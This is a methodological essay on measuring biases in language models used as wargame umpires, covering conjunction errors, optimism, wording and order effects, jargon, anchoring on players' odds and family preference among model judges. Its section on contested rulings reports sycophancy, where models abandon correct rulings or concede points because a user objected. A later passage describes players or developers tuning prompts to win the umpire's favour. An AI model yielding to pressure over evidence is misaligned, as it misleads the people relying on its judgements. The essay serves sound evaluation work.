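In the standard test of the conjunction fallacy, people read about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second. The puzzle appears many times in the training text of language models, so a model may answer correctly only because it has memorised the answer.

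In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) show that testing a model on the familiar version of the puzzle can be very misleading. They tested Jev, a specialized model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use. Jev answered the original puzzle correctly in all 500 responses. An adapted version again asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev got this wrong in all 500 responses, with an average confidence of about 95 per cent. Across 15,000 responses to 30 more puzzles of this kind, it made the same error 54 per cent of the time, and its accuracy varied greatly with the wording and the order of the answers.

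Familiarity can also mislead a model when the question is easier. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed the Linda puzzle to ask whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement, after the description has already stated that she is active in it. The paper prints a faulty answer by o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI has since replaced.

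Unlike Jev, the models a designer would use as an umpire are general chat models, and some of them do much better. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five general chat models on 50 conjunction items. In English, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the conjunction rule in 5 per cent of cases and Mistral Large in 10 per cent. The best recent models have therefore largely stopped making this mistake on short, direct questions.

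The same models did much worse when evidence accumulated. In a second set of items, Cho and Koshiyama added evidence one step at a time, all pointing in the same direction, so the estimate should only have risen or only have fallen. In English, between 28 and 33 per cent of the models' estimates moved the wrong way. Wargames are more like this second task, because each turn adds evidence about what Red will accept.

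Models also make errors on questions a wargamer might ask. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) lists cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 broke basic rules of probability across separate chats, on subjects such as Russian control of the Donbass and a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

### The outcome that the question names

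An umpire usually has to say how likely the player's move is to succeed, and asking about success rather than failure may itself raise the estimate. Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail. They used 60 scenarios, such as a student taking an exam or a shop starting to sell online. The two answers should add up to 100%. For 14 of the models, the total was too high by 4 to 17 points on average. It was 5 points too low for Opus 4.6 and 8 points too low for Sonnet 4.6.

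Cho and Koshiyama score a model by adding its percentages for success and failure and subtracting 100. They call a positive score optimism and a negative score pessimism, but swapping the two percentages would leave the score unchanged. Haiku 4.5 counts as an optimist even though, in a pilot run, it put failure at about 56 per cent on average and success at about 50. The scores do show that, on average, most of these models overestimate whichever outcome the question names, which matters more for umpires.

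A designer can correct for this by asking both questions and averaging the success figure with 100 minus the failure figure. If the umpire gives 60 per cent for success and 50 for failure, the corrected chance of success is 55. This cancels any inflation that affects both answers equally, but it doesn't detect real optimism. If the true chance of success is 50 per cent and the model answers 80 for success and 20 for failure, the answers add up to 100 and the corrected figure is still 80.

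### Evidence from games

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, in which 22 models decided whether a player's action needed a die roll. Almost all their mistakes removed a chance of failure. The models let the action succeed without a roll in 9.26 per cent of cases where experienced game masters had judged that one was needed, but demanded a needless roll in only 0.08 per cent of cases where the action was routine.

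The models made more mistakes when the player told a plausible story. They made the wrong decision 3.63 per cent of the time when the player only stated the action, but 17.05 per cent of the time when the player added an explanation that sounded causal but didn't remove the risk, such as that rough bricks make a wall easy to climb. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 had a higher overall error rate than GPT-5 (18.2 against 14.3 per cent), although GPT-5.5's was lower, at 7.2 per cent.

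These results support the worry about missing failures more than the worry about drama, since a successful climb is less dramatic than a fall. They may also reflect a tendency to please the player, which the study can't separate from a tendency to favour smooth stories. The study left out persuasion and other social skills, on which most diplomatic moves depend.

Epstein's experiment gives some reassurance about umpires that set odds and leave the result to a die. The average implied probability was between 67 and 77 per cent, depending on the method and the model, compared with 74 per cent under the rulebook. The models were therefore not consistently more generous than the rulebook, although both gave the moves better odds than the players had claimed. But Epstein notes that the experiment measures "rulings, not narratives", so it can't show what happens when the model decides the outcome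 by telling the story.

### Adding colour to the same move

To test the effect of vivid detail, a designer can take perhaps 40 moves from an earlier game and write three versions of each. The first is bare. The second adds dull facts, such as a ship's registration number. The third instead adds vivid detail of about the same length, such as rain streaming down the ministry's windows as the envoy climbs the stairs. Because length alone can affect a ruling, the useful comparison is between the second and third versions.

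Somebody who knows the subject should confirm that none of the added details bear on the outcome. When Cho and Koshiyama added one favourable or unfavourable sentence to a scenario, the estimates for the two versions differed by about 20 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet. But many of their sentences contained real evidence that ought to change the estimate, such as a founder's ten years of experience in the industry, so we can't tell how much of the difference was a mistake.

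The umpire should rule on the vivid and dull versions of each move several times, each time in a fresh session, and the designer should compare the average implied probabilities. If the difference between the two versions varies from move to move with a standard deviation of 15 points, 40 moves give a margin of error of about 4.6 points, and 160 moves would halve it.

Comparing only successes and failures would waste much of the data. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether to invest in an unattractive project, with and without money already spent on it, and all 2,000 responses were refusals. Yet in the adapted version, the earlier spending raised its probability of investing from zero to about 9 per cent, equivalent to nearly two faces of a 20-sided die in a game.

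### Comparing a compound move with its parts

The second test uses the probability rule directly. In separate sessions, the designer asks for the chance that the insurer publishes the log, the chance that the minister accepts the offer, and the chance that both happen. If the first two answers are 60 and 30 per cent, a third answer above 30 breaks the rule. The questions should come from the designer's own game, because Jev's perfect score on the familiar puzzle did not show how it would answer an adapted one.

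Ordinary variation between runs can look like a broken rule. Suppose an umpire's answers average 30 per cent for the minister accepting and 25 per cent for both events happening, which is consistent. If each answer varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimate for both events will be the higher one in about a quarter of single comparisons. Averages over ten or twenty runs are much more reliable.

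A related check works when success depends on something unknown. Say the umpire puts the chance that the minister controls the coastguard at 40 per cent. It gives the offer a 60 per cent chance if he does and 10 per cent if he doesn't. The overall chance should then be

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30.

If the umpire answers 50 per cent when asked directly for the overall chance, at least one of its four numbers is wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models against this rule, the law of total probability. The models differed about 4.5-fold in how well they followed it, and longer reasoning was not associated with better results. Inconsistent answers also tended to be less accurate. A designer with limited expert time could therefore have experts first review the moves that fail this check.

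Umpires that choose among several outcomes need one more test. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a well-known human error in which people's estimates for a list of three or more outcomes that covers every possibility tend to add up to more than 100 per cent. To check an umpire for this error, a designer can define release, continued delay, outright refusal and a skirmish so that exactly one must happen, ask for the chance of each separately, and add up the answers. A total of 140 per cent means that the umpire overestimates the outcomes when it is asked about them one at a time.

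### Counting the turns in which nothing happens

Nobody reading a single story notices when an event has replaced a quiet month, so the designer has to count how often each kind of outcome occurs. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test can label each ruling as success, partial success, failure, delay or no change, and separately note any event that no player caused.

In the clearest version of the test, the designer gives the umpire turns in which both sides wait. If 50 such turns produce 35 new crises, the umpire is adding most of the action. Real crises do sometimes get worse while everybody waits, so the umpire should produce some, and the designer needs experts or historical cases to say how many. But the designer can measure the effect of the prompt without them, by running the same turns again and replacing the request for a cohesive narrative with an instruction to list what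 changed, if anything. If quiet turns become much more common, the original wording was suppressing them.

Setting the odds first doesn't fully solve the problem, because the narrator can still soften a failure that the die has already decided. For example, the minister refuses, but his deputy offers Blue something almost as good. To catch this, the designer can ask a reader who hasn't seen the rolls to label each story as a success or a failure, then compare the labels with the rolls. If 40 of 100 moves failed on the die but the reader finds only 25 failures, the narrator has turned about 15 failures into successes.

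### Asking for the odds before and after the story

The most direct test compares the odds the umpire states with how often the move succeeds in its stories. The designer first asks for the odds of a move several times, with no story, and takes the average. The same model then narrates the turn 100 times, with no odds or die, and a reader counts the successes. If the stated chance is 30 per cent but the move succeeds in 55 of the 100 stories, telling the story has added about 25 points. The margin of error on that count is about 10 points either way, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. The test shows that the umpire's ruling depends on how the designer asks, but not which figure is closer to the truth.

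A variation of this test measures how much a finished story affects a later estimate. The designer gives the umpire the move and a story in which the move succeeded, then asks how likely success was beforehand. In a separate session, the designer asks the same question with a story in which the move failed. An umpire that judged only the starting situation would give about the same answer both times. If the answers differ greatly, any odds the umpire states after narrating are of little use.

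The same set-up can test remedies. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes prompts that ask the model how often similar events happened before it considers the details of the case, and others that ask what could have prevented the outcome. Both give the model a reason to consider the dull result before it gives a number. Warning the model is probably not enough. When Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, its average estimate fell by only 3.6 points.

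### When surprises matter more than likelihood

There is a good argument for keeping some of this bias. Many wargames are run to show planners something they hadn't thought of, and an umpire that always chose the most likely result would rarely do that. Hogan and Brennen, in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, don't expect a game to find a single correct answer, because real outcomes depend on many small details that no scenario contains.

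This case for surprises holds for exploratory games, which Panda and Reddie distinguish from games that analysts repeat to draw inferences. If a ministry wants to know what could go wrong with its offer, it is useful to consider that an admiral might defect, even if the chance is only one in fifty, as long as nobody reports the defection as a forecast. The argument also applies to training when the point is to practise reacting to a shock.

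An umpire that favours the best story can mislead anyone who counts outcomes or compares plans. Hogan and Brennen ran their Azuristan crisis 20 times for each of three pairings of leaders. War broke out once with two doves, 4 times with a dove and a hawk, and 14 times with two hawks. They warn against trusting the raw probabilities, but conclude that repeated games can show how personalities and policies cause outcomes. But the hawks' instructions mentioned starting a war if necessary, and most readers would expect a story about two such leaders to end in war. The difference may reflect how such leaders behave, or only how stories about them usually end.

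Even an exploratory game needs mundane problems as well as dramatic ones. If every surprise is a coup, a defection or a leaked recording, the players never face ordinary delays, such as an insurer's lawyer taking six weeks to approve a press release, and delays like that ruin real plans. One solution is to stop the umpire from choosing the surprises. In HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about AI incidents, which Hogan and Brennen also automated, players draw random complications. A wargame designer could do the same with a deck that includes dull complications and plenty of blank cards, and so decide how often nothing happens.

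## Testing whether wording and order sway the ruling

Suppose two Blue players make the same offer to Red's foreign minister. One writes, "Privately offer a handover in a neutral port." The other takes 150 words to describe the handover as a calibrated off-ramp, gives it a 75 per cent chance of success, and thanks the umpire for its careful work on the last turn. The umpire should give both moves the same odds unless the longer one contains a fact that bears on the minister's answer. The odds also shouldn't depend on whether Blue's move or Red's comes first in the prompt.

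Most of the evidence on the effects of wording and order comes from models that compare two written answers, not from wargames. The exception is Epstein's measure of how closely rulings follow the player's stated odds.

### Length, tone and borrowed authority

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, asked seven language models, two from 2024 and five from 2026, which of two answers to the same question was better. One answer in each pair was known to be better. The researchers then made a change that should not affect the verdict, such as padding one answer with redundant sentences, and asked again. Most of the changes come from CALM, a catalogue of biases in model judges.

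A judge may also change its verdict simply because it is answering a second time. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent each original prompt twice and calculated

excess = share of verdicts changed by the edit − share changed by repetition.

For example, suppose an edit changes a judge's verdict on 20 of 100 prompts, and chance alone changes 10 in 100. Chance will undo about 2 of the 20 changes and add about 8 among the other 80 prompts, so about 26 verdicts will differ. Subtracting the 10 expected from chance leaves an excess of 16. The measure can therefore understate the bias of a judge whose verdicts vary by chance, but it doesn't overstate it. The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts.

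| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
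| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |

Padding an answer helped it with GPT-3.5 Turbo but hurts it with the 2026 models, so a player who learned to write at length for an older umpire may now lose because of it. The two padding rows also show that a test can miss a bias against padding if only the worse answer is padded. The ruling barely changes, because the judge would have rejected that answer anyway. A designer should therefore pad strong moves as well as weak ones.

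Emotional tone has the largest effect. When GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the 2026 models chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often. Some of this drop may be sound judgement. The better answers were better partly because they were clearer, and one angry rewrite includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may have changed more than the tone. They add a similar caveat about citations, since a judge may be right to mark down an invented source.

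The experiment did not test a confident tone. The closest things it tested were an invented citation and a claimed majority. Adding the citation to an answer made 2026 models less likely to choose it, and claiming a majority changed few of their verdicts, so a player would gain little from either. All the tests compared two answers, so they don't show how writing "this will certainly work" would affect the odds an umpire gives a single move.

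Specialized decision models such as Jev were more easily swayed than the 2026 language models, though the language models cost 37 times as much to run. Giving the better answer an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 per cent, and all eight decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested were sensitive to order. In four of the tests, including order and tone, the median decision model kept its verdict on about a fifth of the prompts while its probability moved by more than 10 points, equivalent to more than two faces of a 20-sided die.

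### Jargon, and the case of human judges

Jargon could matter a great deal in wargames because many players come from professions that use a lot of it. The best recent experiment, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), measured jargon's effect on people. Language models produced 68 debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side tried to exploit a bias by repeatedly returning to its first argument (which the study calls anchoring), using professional-sounding terms, adding length, or committing logical fallacies.

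Each of 369 participants judged one debate. Together, the four techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, but none was statistically significant on its own. The longer arguments also contained an extra reason with supporting facts, so participants who found them persuasive were not necessarily making a mistake.

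Liu and colleagues used six language models only to screen the debates, keeping a manipulated debate if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. This selected for debates that sway models, so the study can't show how often jargon sways them. It does show that having people make the rulings would not solve the problem. The human participants were also sensitive to order. They identified the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing that person spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second.

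To test whether jargon sways the ruling, a designer can submit "ask the insurer to publish the ship's position log" and then, in a fresh session, "task the underwriter to execute a maritime transparency effort by releasing track data". Someone who knows the field should confirm that the two versions mean the same thing, since a technical term sometimes specifies a method that the plain version leaves open.

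### What a reversal rate shows

Order matters most when the umpire receives rival moves together, as in Snow Globe, where one prompt contains both leaders' plans. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), having them compare pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of the pairs, and in 78.8 per cent when the judge was Google's Gemma 2. Across the panel, the judges chose the answer shown first 77.8 per cent of the time. The study also found a modest preference for answers from the judge's own family.

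A judge that ignores order will still contradict itself sometimes. Suppose it prefers Blue's plan to Red's with probability *p* whichever comes first, and its two verdicts are independent. It reverses itself if it chooses Blue and then Red, or Red and then Blue:

P(reversal) = *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

This rate is largest when *p* is one half, where the judge is in effect tossing a coin for every verdict and reverses itself 50 per cent of the time. A rate clearly above 50 per cent therefore means that the order is influencing the verdicts. For example, a judge that always chose whichever plan came first would reverse itself every time.

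A rate below 50 per cent does not clear the umpire. Suppose Blue's plan wins 95 per cent of the time when it comes first and 75 per cent when it comes second. The reversal rate is then

0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 27.5 per cent,

although the order changes Blue's chances by 20 points. To catch this, the designer can count how often the first plan wins when every pair appears in both orders. Without an order effect the answer is half the time, and in this example it is 60 per cent.

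Differences between the models may explain why the panel's result doesn't match the small order effects in the table above. Awuni and colleagues used compressed versions of 2024 models that run on modest hardware, so large order effects seem to be mainly a problem of older and smaller models. But an organization that keeps sensitive material off outside servers may well be using such a model.

The order of events in the game should sometimes affect the ruling. If Blue's frigate reaches the port before the seized ship, Blue should have an advantage. The designer should state the time of each move in the prompt, so that the umpire doesn't have to infer it from the order of the paragraphs.

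### The player's own odds

Anchoring usually means that a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate toward it. An umpire that reads "75 per cent chance of success" may estimate a chance closer to 75 per cent than it otherwise would. The closest measure of this from a wargame is Epstein's correlation, described earlier, between the players' stated odds and the difficulty that the umpire set.

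The score ranged from −0.60 to −0.93 under the semi-rigid method and from −0.14 to −0.41 under the free method, and was +0.09 for the panel. Changing the method moved it by 0.46 for Opus 5 and 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while switching models moved it by at most 0.33. The software running the model may also matter, since under the free method Opus 5 scored −0.14 when sent only the umpire's prompt and −0.41 inside an agent program with its own instructions and tools.

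These correlations measure how consistently an umpire lowers the difficulty as the claimed odds rise, but not by how much. The rulebook lowers the difficulty by four points for every 20 points of claimed odds. An umpire that lowered it by only one point would also score close to −1, but its players would gain much less by exaggerating. The correlations also can't show that the claims caused the rulings, because players may claim higher odds for better moves, and a good umpire would then rate those moves as less difficult without reading the claims.

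To separate these explanations, the designer can submit the same move with a claim of 40 per cent in some sessions and 70 per cent in others. Under the rulebook, the higher claim lowers the difficulty from 13 to 7 and raises the player's chance of success by 30 percentage points. An umpire that ignores claims would give the same average odds in both cases.

Epstein warns that a less anchored umpire is not necessarily more accurate. If Blue's player says 70 per cent because they have negotiated with this minister, an umpire that ignores the figure discards useful information.

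### When a player contests a ruling

A player who objects to a ruling may have spotted a real mistake, but a language model may change its ruling merely because somebody objected. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compared two ways of presenting the same disagreement. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions from five collections, and paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. The model either received the conflicting answer as a user's reply or saw both answers side by side and chose between them. The models adopted the conflicting answer more often when it came as a reply. Detailed reasoning made them more likely to accept the conflicting answer even when the reasoning's conclusion was wrong, and a casual remark such as "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" swayed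 them more than a formal critique.

A model is sometimes right to give way to an objection, so Kim and Khashabi counted separately how often models abandoned right answers and how often they abandoned wrong ones. A wargame has no answer key, but a designer can still present the same objection in two ways, as a reply from the player and in a fresh session that weighs it against the ruling, and compare the results. If the objection raises the odds by 15 points in the first case and by 5 in the second, about 10 points come from the presentation. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier and were answering questions rather than umpiring, so the effect on a current umpire could be larger or smaller.

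The umpire may also leave its odds unchanged but concede the point in its explanation. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, scores the reasoning and the final answer separately and treats the reasoning as the more sensitive measure. Such a concession matters in a wargame because later rulings may build on it. If the umpire writes that the minister probably does control the coastguard, that may help Blue later even though this move still fails. But these concessions are not easy to identify. The two models that did most of the labelling in the study disagreed on some part of the label in 23.2 per cent of the single-turn cases, and a third model had to decide.

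*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) also tests whether a simulated judge remarks on something no attentive judge would let pass. In its scripts, advocates break courtroom decorum, provoke the judge, or concede a large part of their own case. In the seized-ship game, Blue could admit halfway through its argument that the minister has no authority over the coastguard. If the umpire gives the same odds as before, it has not taken the admission into account.

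None of these experiments tests plain flattery. A designer can test it by adding a sentence of praise to some moves and a complaint about the last ruling to others, then comparing the odds with those for the unchanged moves.

Letting players object only after the die roll also creates a bias, because only those who failed have a reason to object. Suppose 60 of 100 moves succeed, and the umpire then reverses a fifth of the 40 failures. The success rate rises to 68 per cent even if every original ruling was sound. Epstein's software has an option that avoids this by showing the player the umpire's reasoning and allowing one reply before the roll. Epstein hasn't tested whether the rulings withstand these replies, because players can't reply in a replay of logged moves.

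### Writing for the umpire

Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* describes a game about a zombie outbreak in which the author played the United States. On the first turn he proposed a joint taskforce to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, listed how the cooperation would grow, and ended with a sentence beginning "The goal is to". The next headlines reported that the partnership had gone ahead. On the second turn he sent the African Union a proposal of more than a hundred words that reused much of the first text, mentioned the "earlier success", and again ended by stating his goal. The African Union taskforce went ahead too.

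The offers may have succeeded on their merits, and one game can't show otherwise. But players learn from results like these which moves work, and they write more moves like them without meaning to exploit the umpire. The Call of Cthulhu study described earlier suggests that adding explanations that sound causal but leave the risk unchanged could help a move succeed, since such explanations made the models' errors far more common.

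Even a small advantage of this kind can decide a comparison between players. Suppose two teams make 20 moves a game, every move deserves a 50 per cent chance, and one team has found a phrasing that adds 10 percentage points. That team will average 12 successes a game and the other 10. The difference is easily lost in the randomness of a single game, but over 50 games the totals will be about 600 and 500, a gap too large to plausibly be chance. An analyst may then report that the first team plans better, when its advantage comes from wording its moves in a way that this umpire favours.

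The problem is worse when the players are language models, because a developer can run hundreds of games and keep whichever prompt scores highest. This selects for phrasing that persuades the umpire, even if the developer isn't looking for it.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to hide the players' stated odds from the umpire, and the players can still record their estimates for the discussion afterwards. However, the umpire then loses the information in an honest and well-informed estimate. A compromise is to have the umpire set its odds first, then show it the player's figure and reasons, and log both rulings. This doesn't work with Epstein's rigid or semi-rigid method, in which the player's estimate sets the starting difficulty.

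To reduce order effects, the umpire can rule on two moves in both orders and average the odds. With the specialized decision models, Lukassen and colleagues found that this doubled the number of model calls and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Telling the model to ignore the order is not enough, because every prompt in their experiment did so and all eight decision models were still biased. Six players' moves can be listed in 720 orders, but rotating the list so that each move appears once in each place takes only six calls.

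Averaging works less well when the umpire only names a winner. As Awuni and colleagues point out, a pair whose winner changes with the order becomes a tie, which loses any real preference the judge had. Odds of 70 and 50 per cent average to 60, which keeps more of the information. Two stories can't be averaged, which is another reason to set the odds before telling the story.

A length limit is easy for software to enforce and stops players from giving the umpire too much text, but it penalizes plans that need several conditions. A 50-word limit would have cut the stages of cooperation from the American player's proposal to the African Union. Separate limits for the action, the reasons and the supporting facts do less harm than a single overall limit, though players will tend to fill whatever space they get.

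The most thorough remedy is to have another model rewrite every move in a neutral form and send the umpire only that version. This can remove padding, jargon, tone and flattery in one step, but the rewriting can lose things that matter:

- A condition may disappear, such as Blue's instruction to withdraw the offer if the admiral hears of it.
- A vague move may come out as a competent one. If "do something about the insurer" becomes "ask the insurer to publish the position log", the rewriter has done the player's planning, and a game meant to compare planners no longer does so.
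- The wording may be part of the move. A tactful letter to the minister could succeed where a blunt one fails, and a neutral summary makes them identical.

For letters and speeches, the designer can pass the exact text to the umpire in a separate field, marked as addressed to a character in the game. The umpire then reads some persuasive writing again, but it is at least aimed at the character rather than the umpire.

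The rewriter also needs testing. CALM prompted GPT-4-Turbo to change only the tone, yet some of its rewrites changed almost every language-model judge's verdict and others changed almost none, so some may have altered the substance. A designer can give the rewriter a plain and an embellished version of the same 40 moves and have the umpire rule on the originals and the rewrites. If the odds differ by 12 points between the two originals and by 3 between the two rewrites, rewriting has removed most of the embellishment's effect. Someone still has to compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals, because a rewriter that dropped the same condition from both versions would pass this test.

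## Measuring whether the umpire favours its own model family

A language model that umpires a wargame may have to rule on moves written by itself or by another model from the same family. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own text more than the text's quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency toward text from other models in the same family, such as the large and small versions of Meta's Llama 3.1.

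Suppose a ministry uses a Gemini model as umpire to test whether Claude or Gemini plans better for Blue. If the umpire gives its own family's moves a few extra points, the ministry may pick the wrong planner. When one model plays every side, as in the game by Rivera and colleagues, the bias gives no side an obvious advantage, but it could make every side's plans succeed too often. In a game between people and a model from the umpire's family, only the model would benefit.

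Zheng and colleagues listed this bias among the faults of model judges in 2023. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, credit Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) with showing that model judges can recognize their own text and tend to choose it. But a strong model may often choose its own answers because they are better, so later studies have concentrated on separating bias from quality.

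In the experiments below, models judged answers, plans or reasoning, so none tests whether a wargame umpire favours moves from its own model family.

### Every family judges every pair

The study by Awuni and colleagues, which also measured how often verdicts reverse with the order of the answers, was designed mainly to measure family preference. It used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts from three public collections. Four families make six pairs, and a judge from every family compared every pair in both orders:

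194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgements.

No judge saw answers that it had written itself, so the experiment measures family preference and not self-preference.

An answer's score was its average over the two presentation orders, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If the winner changed with the order, both answers got 0.5. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gave that family's answers.

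| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

(The figures for Llama differ by 0.001 because of rounding.)

### Why the candidate has to stay the same

The obvious way to look for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. Every comparison shares out one point, so each judge's support for the four families adds up to 2. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620, which leaves the other families an average of

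(2 − 0.620) / 3 = 0.460.

The difference is 0.160, which looks like a strong bias. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004, so it looks fair.

But the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. Awuni and colleagues estimated each family's overall strength from its wins and losses, and found that the obvious measure of favouritism had a 0.95 correlation with strength, so it mostly measured which family wrote good answers.

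They therefore hold the candidate fixed and change the judge. If P(*j*, *c*) is the support that judge *j* gives candidate family *c*, the lift for family *f* is

lift(*f*) = P(*f*, *f*) − average of P(*j*, *f*) over the other judges *j*.

This is 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076 for Qwen and 0.497 − 0.421 = 0.076 for Yi, so the two judges favour their own families by the same amount, although they seemed very different.

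A little algebra shows what went wrong. Write each judge's support as

P(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + *g*(*j*, *c*),

where *b* is the candidate family's strength and *g* is whatever this particular judge adds for this particular family. The values of *b* add up to zero, as do the values of *g* for each judge and for each family. The obvious measure then equals 4/3 × (*b* + *g*) for the judge's own family, while the lift equals 4/3 × *g*. For Qwen, strength contributes 0.084 and preference 0.076, which together make 0.160. For Yi, a strength of −0.080 almost exactly hides a preference of 0.076.

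The lift averaged 6.7 percentage points across the four families, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 8.4. It stayed positive in each of 72 other reasonable analyses of the data, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Two human annotators compared some of the same answers without knowing which model had written them, and adjusting for their verdicts did not shrink the lift. However, they agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so they may have missed small differences in quality.

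The lift compares a judge with the other judges, so a fair judge can appear biased when the others favour their own families. Suppose the Gemma, Qwen and Yi judges each give their own family 6 points more than it deserves. Each judge's support has a fixed total, so each takes 2 points from each of the other three families. Llama's answers then lose 2 points with all three judges, and a fair Llama judge shows a lift of 2 points. Much of Llama's actual lift of 3.4 points could have arisen this way.

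The average may also be too low, because scoring a pair as a tie when the winner changed with the order hides any preference the judge had in that pair. Among pairs with the same winner in both orders, the lift was 21.1 points. But far more of those pairs came from the consistent Qwen judge than from the erratic Gemma judge, so this figure isn't a corrected estimate.

### Familiar text and shared assumptions

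Awuni and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that judges favour text they can easily predict. They measured how predictable an answer was to a judge by the probability the judge assigned to each successive fragment of the text. This probability was typically about 50 per cent for answers from the judge's own family and 25 per cent for answers from other families.

They then fitted a statistical model to predict which answers a judge would support. Adding this familiarity to the model reduced the coefficient for belonging to the judge's family by 61 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.116. Familiarity and family preference are therefore closely associated, but this does not prove that familiarity causes any of the preference. Something else could make text from the judge's family both easier to predict and more attractive, and adding a variable to this kind of model can change the coefficients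 for technical reasons. A better test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

If familiarity does matter, players from outside the umpire's model family could also benefit from it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that judges give predictable text higher scores whoever wrote it. An umpire that did this would tend to underrate strange plans, which is a serious fault in a game meant to discover them.

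Models from the same family can share assumptions as well as a style. In the seized-ship game, Blue's model may assume that insurers cooperate with governments, and an umpire trained on similar material may assume the same. The umpire will then give Blue's plan good odds even if it is completely reworded. Awuni and colleagues cite related evidence from Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that judge models favour models that behave like themselves.

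### Smaller and contrary results

Other studies that control for quality find effects of different sizes, and sometimes in the opposite direction. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also holds the candidate family fixed and changes the judge. It reports lifts of 3.8 points for Gemma and 2.6 for Llama, but −2.8 for Qwen, meaning the Qwen judge was harsher on Qwen candidates than the other judges were. Qwen's lift therefore varies between studies, so a designer could not correct a Qwen umpire's rulings by subtracting the 7.6 points found in the four-family study.

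*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracts the human score for an answer from each judge's score, then subtracts the average of that difference for judges from other families. None of the three families it tested had a preference for its own models larger than chance would produce, with estimates from −0.035 to +0.028 standard deviations.

Many designers will use newer, closed models as umpires. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, analysed 7,489 verdicts to see whether judges from the families of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were more lenient to their own family. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses, it found that judges were modestly less likely to call a response from their own family unacceptable. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study, found a much larger effect. Judges ranking eight answers placed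 the two from their own family 1.27 places higher, on average, than judges from other families did.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* surveys earlier work and describes self-preference as real but small, and due largely to style. It reports that Chen and colleagues tested judges on tasks with checkable answers and found that strong judges' self-preference was mostly justified, because their own answers were right. The paper's own analysis finds that models share a preference for model-written text, and detects no additional preference for the judge's own model. If umpires share this preference, choosing an umpire unrelated to the players would make a contest between two models fairer, but a person playing against a model would still be at a disadvantage.

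### Changing the name and leaving the text alone

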